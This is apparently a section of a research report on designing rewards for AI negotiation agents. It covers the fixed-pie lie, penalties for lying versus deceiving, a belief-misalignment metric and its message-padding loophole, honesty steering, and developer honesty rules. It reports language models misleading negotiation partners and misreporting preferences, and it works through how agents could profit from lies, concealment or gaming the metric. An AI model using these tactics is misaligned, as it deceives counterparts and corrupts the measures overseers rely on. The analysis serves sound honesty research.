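Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, studied how a negotiator can take more than a fair share while appearing fair. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5, while she values each apple at $10 and doesn't want the oranges. An honest, equal split gives her two apples and him the rest, worth $20 to each. Instead, she says she likes all fruit equally and suggests taking the apples and leaving him the oranges. This appears to give each of them $15 worth of fruit, but her share is worth $30 to her.

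Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie because the woman pretends that both sides want the same things and can only divide a fixed amount of value. She gains $10 and the man loses $5, so an agent in her position would have reason to lie if it gave its partner's welfare any weight below 2. Even an agent rewarded for the true joint total would gain, because the lie raises that total from $40 to $45.

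Pretending to share the other side's priorities is most useful to a negotiator who already knows them. Gratch and colleagues compared every possible pair of rankings of five issues and found that this lie never hurt the liar. When the negotiators could divide each issue freely, it always helped unless their rankings were the same. When a negotiator had to learn the other side's ranking by asking questions and revealing something in return, honesty sometimes did better.

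They also showed 75 people a scripted negotiation over fruit and asked whether they would accept the final offer. The offer was the same for everyone, but the other negotiator's statements differed.

| Other negotiator's statements | Accepted | Fairness of offer, out of 5 | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Nothing about own preferences | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

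The lie made the same offer more acceptable without making it more valuable, so a designer who measured welfare by acceptance or perceived fairness would reward an agent for telling it. The study was small and hypothetical, but Nazari and Gratch, in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, found the same pattern in face-to-face negotiations. Dishonest negotiators did better while seeming fair, although they also showed signs of their dishonesty.

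Language models can exploit a system that relies on stated preferences, but not consistently. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents knew everyone's preferences and submitted rankings to procedures that matched them with partners. Misreporting got some agents better matches at others' expense under one procedure, but often backfired under another. Cosentino and colleagues found that negotiating models accurately represented the other side's priorities when told what they were, but often made concessions without getting enough in return.

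Gratch and colleagues suggest testing a claim with a counteroffer. If a woman claims to like all fruit equally, the man she is negotiating with can offer her the oranges instead of the apples. If she lied, she must either accept a deal worth nothing to her or contradict her claim. An agent could test its partner's claims the same way before relying on them.

### Measuring later, earlier or more cautiously

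The table compares remedies using the running example, where the agent in case 1 again gets the partner to state 1, 1, 8. In the last column, the agent does so by truthfully telling the partner that the ball is signed, which makes the partner's actual values 1, 1, 8. Each entry shows the agent's reward, based on its own score plus the designer's measure of the partner's score.

| When the partner's values are measured | False claim about the ball | Changed wants | Bad tactical advice | True news about the ball |
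|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the deal | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| After the outcome | 13 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Before the conversation | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Average of before and during | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

If the agent says nothing to influence the partner, its reward is 14, unless the ball is signed and the partner's welfare is measured after the outcome. In that case the reward is 15, because the partner discovers the ball's true value.

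Measuring the partner's welfare after the outcome removes the gain from the false claim and the bad advice, while still rewarding true news. It does not stop the agent from changing what the partner wants, and it relies on the partner discovering the truth. If the partner discovers the false claim with probability d, the agent's average reward for making it is 18 − 5d, which is above 14 unless d is at least 80%. In a long contract, the agent could also delay costs until after the measurement.

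The agent cannot influence preferences recorded before the conversation, but those preferences cannot reflect anything the partner learns during it. If the ball is signed, telling the partner would raise the true total from 15 to 18 but lower the agent's reward from 14 to 13, so the agent would have reason to conceal the signature.

A designer who is unsure which statement to trust could combine them. If the statement made during the deal has probability r of being right, the agent's average reward for persuading the partner is 13 + 5r. The agent then gains from persuading the partner if r is above 20%, whether it told the truth or lied. Using the lower of the two possible rewards would always discourage the agent from lying, but would also discourage it from sharing true news. Uncertainty is more useful for deciding when to investigate. Here the two statements imply different best divisions,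 so the designer has reason to find out whether the ball is signed.

In this example, it would be better to record the partner's preferences in advance for each possible fact and check the facts later. The partner could state that its values are 5, 2, 3 if the ball is plain and 1, 1, 8 if it is signed. The agent's reward would then be 13 for all three kinds of unwanted influence and 18 for the true news. Liang and colleagues measured purchase quality similarly, by setting each customer's requirement beforehand and then checking whether the product met it.

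This solution works only if the designer can list the relevant facts in advance, and it ignores any legitimate change of mind. The partner can also still exaggerate. In case 2, a partner that recorded 7, 0, 3 before the conversation would win the book, just as if it had bluffed during the conversation, and checking the ball afterwards would not expose the lie.

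## Does penalising deception work where rewarding welfare does not?

A designer can keep the partner-welfare reward unchanged and subtract a penalty for deception. The penalty can apply to false statements the agent makes or to false beliefs it causes.

A fixed penalty for false statements removes the incentive to lie only if it exceeds what the best lie adds to the agent's reward. The table shows how much several lies from the earlier examples add.

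| Agent's reward | Lie | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | Case 1: overstates the book | 4 |
| Own score + 0.5 × partner's score | Case 1: overstates the book | 1.5 |
| Joint total | Case 2: overstates the book to answer a bluff | 1 |
| Joint total | Says that a plain ball is signed | 4 |
| Fair reward | Case 1: claims to want the ball | 0.75 |
| Partner's welfare only | Says that offer X is gone, when sure that X is worth 3 | 2 |

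A penalty above 4 would remove the gain from all six lies. It would also discourage the agent from stating 4, 5, 1 in case 1, a lie that leaves every welfare reward unchanged. But the penalty has to grow with the stakes, because a penalty of 5 would hardly matter in a negotiation where a lie could gain 400 points.

The penalty must also account for mistakes by whoever judges the statements. Suppose the judge catches 70% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of honest statements. Lying instead of telling the truth then raises the chance of a penalty by only 50 percentage points, so deterring a lie that gains 4 points requires a penalty above 8 points. An honest agent would then lose at least 1.6 points per statement on average. If staying silent carries no penalty, the agent will say nothing unless speaking honestly adds more than that to its reward.

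### Charging for false beliefs

An agent can also mislead by saying nothing. Suppose again that the partner chooses between the book and a ball that it thinks is 60% likely to be signed. The ball is plain, and the agent is rewarded for the joint total. If the agent says nothing, the partner takes the ball, which leaves the partner 2 points worse off but raises the joint total. A penalty for false statements does not apply, because the agent has made none.

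A charge for belief misalignment can cover this case. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, define the measure as

belief misalignment = (error after the conversation − error before it) / number of messages from the speaker.

The error is the sum, over a list of facts, of the gap between the listener's belief and the truth, where a true fact counts as 1 and a false one as 0. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five listed features, when it has only three. The seller answers truthfully, the buyer's error falls from 2 to 0 over three messages, and the score is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. A negative score means the listener ended up better informed.

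Now apply the measure to the plain ball, with one message from the agent and a partner that believes what it hears.

| Agent's message | Joint total | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is plain | 5 | −0.6 |
| Nothing about the ball | 9 | 0 |
| The ball is signed | 9 | +0.4 |

If the designer subtracts m points per unit of misalignment, the agent scores 5 + 0.6m for telling the truth, 9 for staying silent and 9 − 0.4m for lying. Any positive penalty makes silence better than lying, but telling the truth is best only if m is above 6.7. If the designer penalised only increases in misalignment, without rewarding decreases, the agent would always stay silent.

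Dividing by the number of messages creates a loophole. If the agent adds nine harmless messages to its lie, the misalignment falls from 0.4 to 0.04, although the partner is just as wrong. A designer could avoid this by penalising the total change in error.

### Estimating what the listener believes

Abdulhai and colleagues could not observe a listener's beliefs directly, so they had a language model estimate them from the dialogue. For each feature, they asked the model for its best guess about whether the listener thought the feature was true, as a single number with an explanation.

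The experiments used four tasks, with language models in both roles. A seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient on boosting energy, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents divided books, hats and balls. Twenty people then rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
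| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Size of belief changes, whether or not towards the truth | 0.738 |
| Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages judged false | 0.609 |
| Average deceptiveness rating by a model | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment had the highest correlation, at 0.788, but 60 dialogues are too few to firmly establish the ranking. The true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.67 and 0.87.

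The estimates can also be badly wrong. In a published example, a charity worker talks almost entirely about a planned community kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The conversation scores 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues present as a success in detecting deception by omission. But according to the estimated beliefs, the donor already wrongly thought that the charity had helped 100 children before the worker said anything. The score comes from two other changes. The donor supposedly came to believe that only 65% of donations reach children, which the worker never said, and stopped believing in the kitchen just before giving $1.50 towards it. The conversation may well be misleading, but neither change is a good reason to score it as deceptive.

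Penalising false beliefs would still permit some lies, even if the agent's estimate of those beliefs were perfect. Suppose a house is small but has many bedrooms, which the buyer cares about. If the seller falsely calls the house big, the buyer may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms. A true remark about its many bathrooms could lead a buyer to expect bedrooms that do not exist. A penalty for false beliefs could reward the lie and penalise the true remark, while a penalty for false statements would do neither. Abdulhai and colleagues describe both inferences but excluded them from their experiments by treating the features as unrelated.

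### Training a seller to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house-selling task. Several versions used belief misalignment in the reward, either alone or together with task success.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| The same model tuned to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Larger Llama model told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
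| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning for both aims (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The PPO seller's misalignment of 0.11 was 77.6% lower than the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so this percentage is not the share of lies that training removed. Raw scores in this task usually ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling stretched that range evenly, a conversation that left the buyer's accuracy unchanged would score about 0.67. The instruction-tuned seller's 0.49 is below that, so its buyers would have ended up better informed on average, and training would have improved their accuracy further.

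The researchers say the reduction came without significant sacrifice to task performance, but task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Scores varied widely between conversations, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.26, but even with only 100 conversations per seller, the drop would be about four times its standard error. Honest selling would also probably lose some reward, since the house never matched everything the buyer wanted. The seller trained on filtered conversations is better evidence that honesty can come with little loss of performance, because it roughly halved misalignment and kept a task reward of 0.52.

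This is good evidence that training agents not to create false beliefs can work in a simulated sale, but weaker evidence about negotiation. The researchers did not train agents on the item-division game, where the facts in question are the agent's own values, and none of the rewards included the buyer's welfare. A designer therefore cannot tell from these results how a reward for the partner's welfare and a penalty for deception would work together.

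The nutrition and charity tasks come closer to testing well-meant deception, because the nutritionist's advice was meant to help the patient and donations would help children. A model judge marked 12% of the nutritionists' messages and 17% of the charity workers' as deceptive, compared with 36% for house sellers and 40% in item division. Across eight models with no instruction to deceive, average belief misalignment was highest in the charity task, at 0.53, although the default instructions there asked for accurate information. The models misled people even in tasks with good aims, but none had been trained on the listener's welfare.

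Ordinary instruction tuning cut the smaller Llama model's misalignment from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task but raised the larger model's from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task.

### Inflated claims that fool nobody

Game theory allows a more exact comparison between a penalty for lying and a partner weight. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. As before, the agent's true need lies between 0 and 1, the partner wants to concede exactly that amount, and the agent wants b more. The agent now states a number, and its payoff falls by c times the square of the difference between that number and its true need.

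If the partner takes the number at face value, the charge has the same effect as a partner weight. An exaggeration of x then causes the partner a loss of x², and the agent's penalty is cx². With b = 0.2, either a charge of 1 or a partner weight of 1 halves the exaggeration from 0.2 to 0.1.

With a partner that understands the agent's motives, the charge works much better. Suppose every agent exaggerates and the partner corrects for it. An agent that imitates one with slightly greater need gains 2b per unit of extra concession, and pays 2c times its exaggeration for each unit it adds to its claim. These amounts balance if claims rise with need at the rate

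b / (c × exaggeration).

Each level of need then has its own inflated claim, so the partner can work out the truth. This holds until claims approach the maximum, 1. The neediest agents all claim 1, so the partner can't tell them apart. The table shows the results for b = 0.2 in the simplest case, with a single group at the top.

| Charge c | Claim by an agent whose need is 0.3 | Agents that all claim 1 | Partner's average loss |
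|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | Need above 0.37 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.48 | Need above 0.73 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 0.35 | Need above 0.92 | 0.00004 |

Without a penalty for deception, the partner's average loss is 0.061. A weight of 1 on the partner's welfare reduces it to 0.031, and a weight of 9 reduces it to 0.007. A penalty of 1 protects this partner better than even a weight as large as 9. The penalty gives an agent with low need less to gain from imitating one with high need, so the agents' claims become informative even though almost all of them are false.

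The agent can't avoid the penalty by simply telling the truth, because its partner expects exaggeration and would underestimate its need. With a penalty of 1, a partner that hears "0.60" infers a need of 0.41. The agent therefore exaggerates and incurs an average penalty of 0.029, even though its lies mostly deceive nobody. If the two sides wanted the same concession, it could tell the truth and incur no penalty.

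Adding a partner weight to the charge changes little. Agents below the top group exaggerate exactly as much as before, because a slightly excessive concession barely harms the partner, leaving almost no loss for the weight to count. With a charge of 1, adding a partner weight of 1 only shrinks the top group from needs above 0.73 to needs above 0.76 and reduces the partner's loss from 0.0017 to 0.0012.

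Kartik also lets agents be silent or vague without penalty, assuming every agent wants to appear as needy as possible. If the partner interprets silence as the lowest need and a range as its lowest value, silence gains the agent nothing and the results still hold. This protection relies on a sceptical partner, but Jin and colleagues found that people are often too trusting when others withhold information.

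### Should the charge be for lying or for deceiving?

Kartik assumes that a truthful message can describe the agent's need exactly, but real language is less precise. For example, a delivery firm may have to describe its service as "standard" or "express", even though standard services vary in speed. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) study what happens when even the literal truth gives a somewhat distorted picture.

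In their model, a sender wants the receiver to believe that some quantity is high. The literally truthful message equals what the sender knows plus some noise from the language. The sender incurs a lying penalty for departing from this message, and a deception penalty if the receiver's belief differs from the sender's own. The receiver knows the sender's incentives and allows for them. Suppose the quantity and the noise vary equally, and the sender knows the quantity exactly.

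| Lying cost | Deception cost | Average overstatement | Receiver's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 44% |

A higher lying cost keeps the sender closer to the literal truth, which reduces overstatement but leaves more of the language's noise in the message. A higher deception cost instead makes the sender correct for that noise, so the message is more informative. The receiver then responds to it more strongly, which gives the sender more reason to overstate.

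Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the least costly way to get nearly complete information is to combine a very high deception cost with some tolerance for lying. With no lying cost at all, nothing anchors the messages, and this kind of communication breaks down. Penalising mainly messages that are both untrue and deceptive can bring the sender's expected costs close to zero.

The advice to penalise deception but tolerate false statements suits a partner that knows how much the agent overstates. A person who meets a negotiation agent once may take an overstatement literally and be misled, so the designer has more reason to penalise false statements too.

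### Changing the model instead of the reward

Another approach changes the model's internal activity. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 200 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt called for a true answer and the other for a lie. They measured the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of prompt, then shifted the activity towards honesty while the model answered new questions. When told to lie, the model answered honestly 60% of the time with this steering and 20% without it. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.7%.

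The researchers also tested a sales agent in conversations with a simulated buyer. Steering it towards honesty generally reduced its sales, but at a given level of honesty, steered agents sold more than agents that were only prompted to behave differently.

Steering can target particular kinds of lie. Huan and colleagues found separate directions for white and malicious lies, and for lies by statement and by omission. A model steered towards white lies told the baker of a slightly burnt, unpleasant cake that it was "divine". The researchers think some white lies may be necessary for social or strategic reasons, and recommend suppressing mainly harmful lies. That would still let the agent tell many of the paternalistic lies that a partner-welfare reward can encourage.

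Steering avoids the need to judge every statement, but it does not change the agent's incentives. If the agent kept training on its own score, lies that raised the score would still earn more reward. The 60% figure also shows the method is far from complete, even for simple questions with known answers.

### Company rules that separate honesty from care

Some developers' published rules require honesty separately, rather than expecting it to follow from concern for people's welfare. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's rules around five values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following relevant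 norms and doing reliable work.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but says that models should follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and applicable instructions rather than act on their own view of what is good for everyone. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. An agent that lied whenever it judged the result to be better would raise a similar problem.

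*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, is stricter about well-meant lies than most people are. The January 2026 text rules out even white lies, along with false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. It makes honesty almost, but not quite, an absolute constraint. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. In this report's terms, Claude owes its partner honesty even if the partner weight is low.

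These rules describe intended behaviour but do not guarantee it. In the rice-haggling experiment, Claude and GPT models that knew both sides' limits were usually misleading about their own.

### Should honesty outrank welfare?

A penalty for deception still lets the agent lie when the gain from lying exceeds the penalty. A designer could instead make honesty a rule that no amount of welfare can override. The agent would first discard every statement it believes to be false, then choose the remaining statement with the highest reward.

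One argument for such a rule is that the partner could believe the agent's statements without knowing its reward. If honesty depends on the weight on the partner's welfare or a penalty for deception, the partner has to work out whether a given lie would increase the agent's reward. The rule also removes exceptions that depend on the agent's own judgement, where an overconfident agent does the most damage. In Kőszegi's model, binding a caring doctor to the best treatment helps patients who understand the doctor's motives.

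The argument is stronger for an agent that talks to millions of people. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the reason given in Anthropic's constitution, that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. A lie that helps one partner may make many others doubt true statements, and a reward based on one deal does not account for that harm.

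The main argument against an absolute rule is that some lies prevent serious harm. Few people would condemn the husband who denies that there are sleeping pills in the house. An absolute rule can also put an agent at a disadvantage in ordinary bargaining. In case 2, an agent that answers a bluff honestly scores 4 instead of 10, although it could reduce this loss by testing the partner's claims or refusing the deal. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, strict literal truth can also make messages less informative.

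How well a penalty works depends largely on what it covers. If it covers only false statements, the agent can still mislead through silence, selective disclosure and framing. If the agent must correct every false belief, it may have to reveal the lowest price its owner would accept, and few owners would use such an agent. An intermediate rule could forbid lies and deliberately misleading truths but let the agent decline to answer.

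Declining to answer protects a secret only if the agent does so consistently. If a seller's agent says "there is no other bidder" when that is true and declines to comment when it is false, the buyer can work out what its silence means. To keep the information private without lying, the agent would have to decline in both cases, even when a truthful answer would help its owner.
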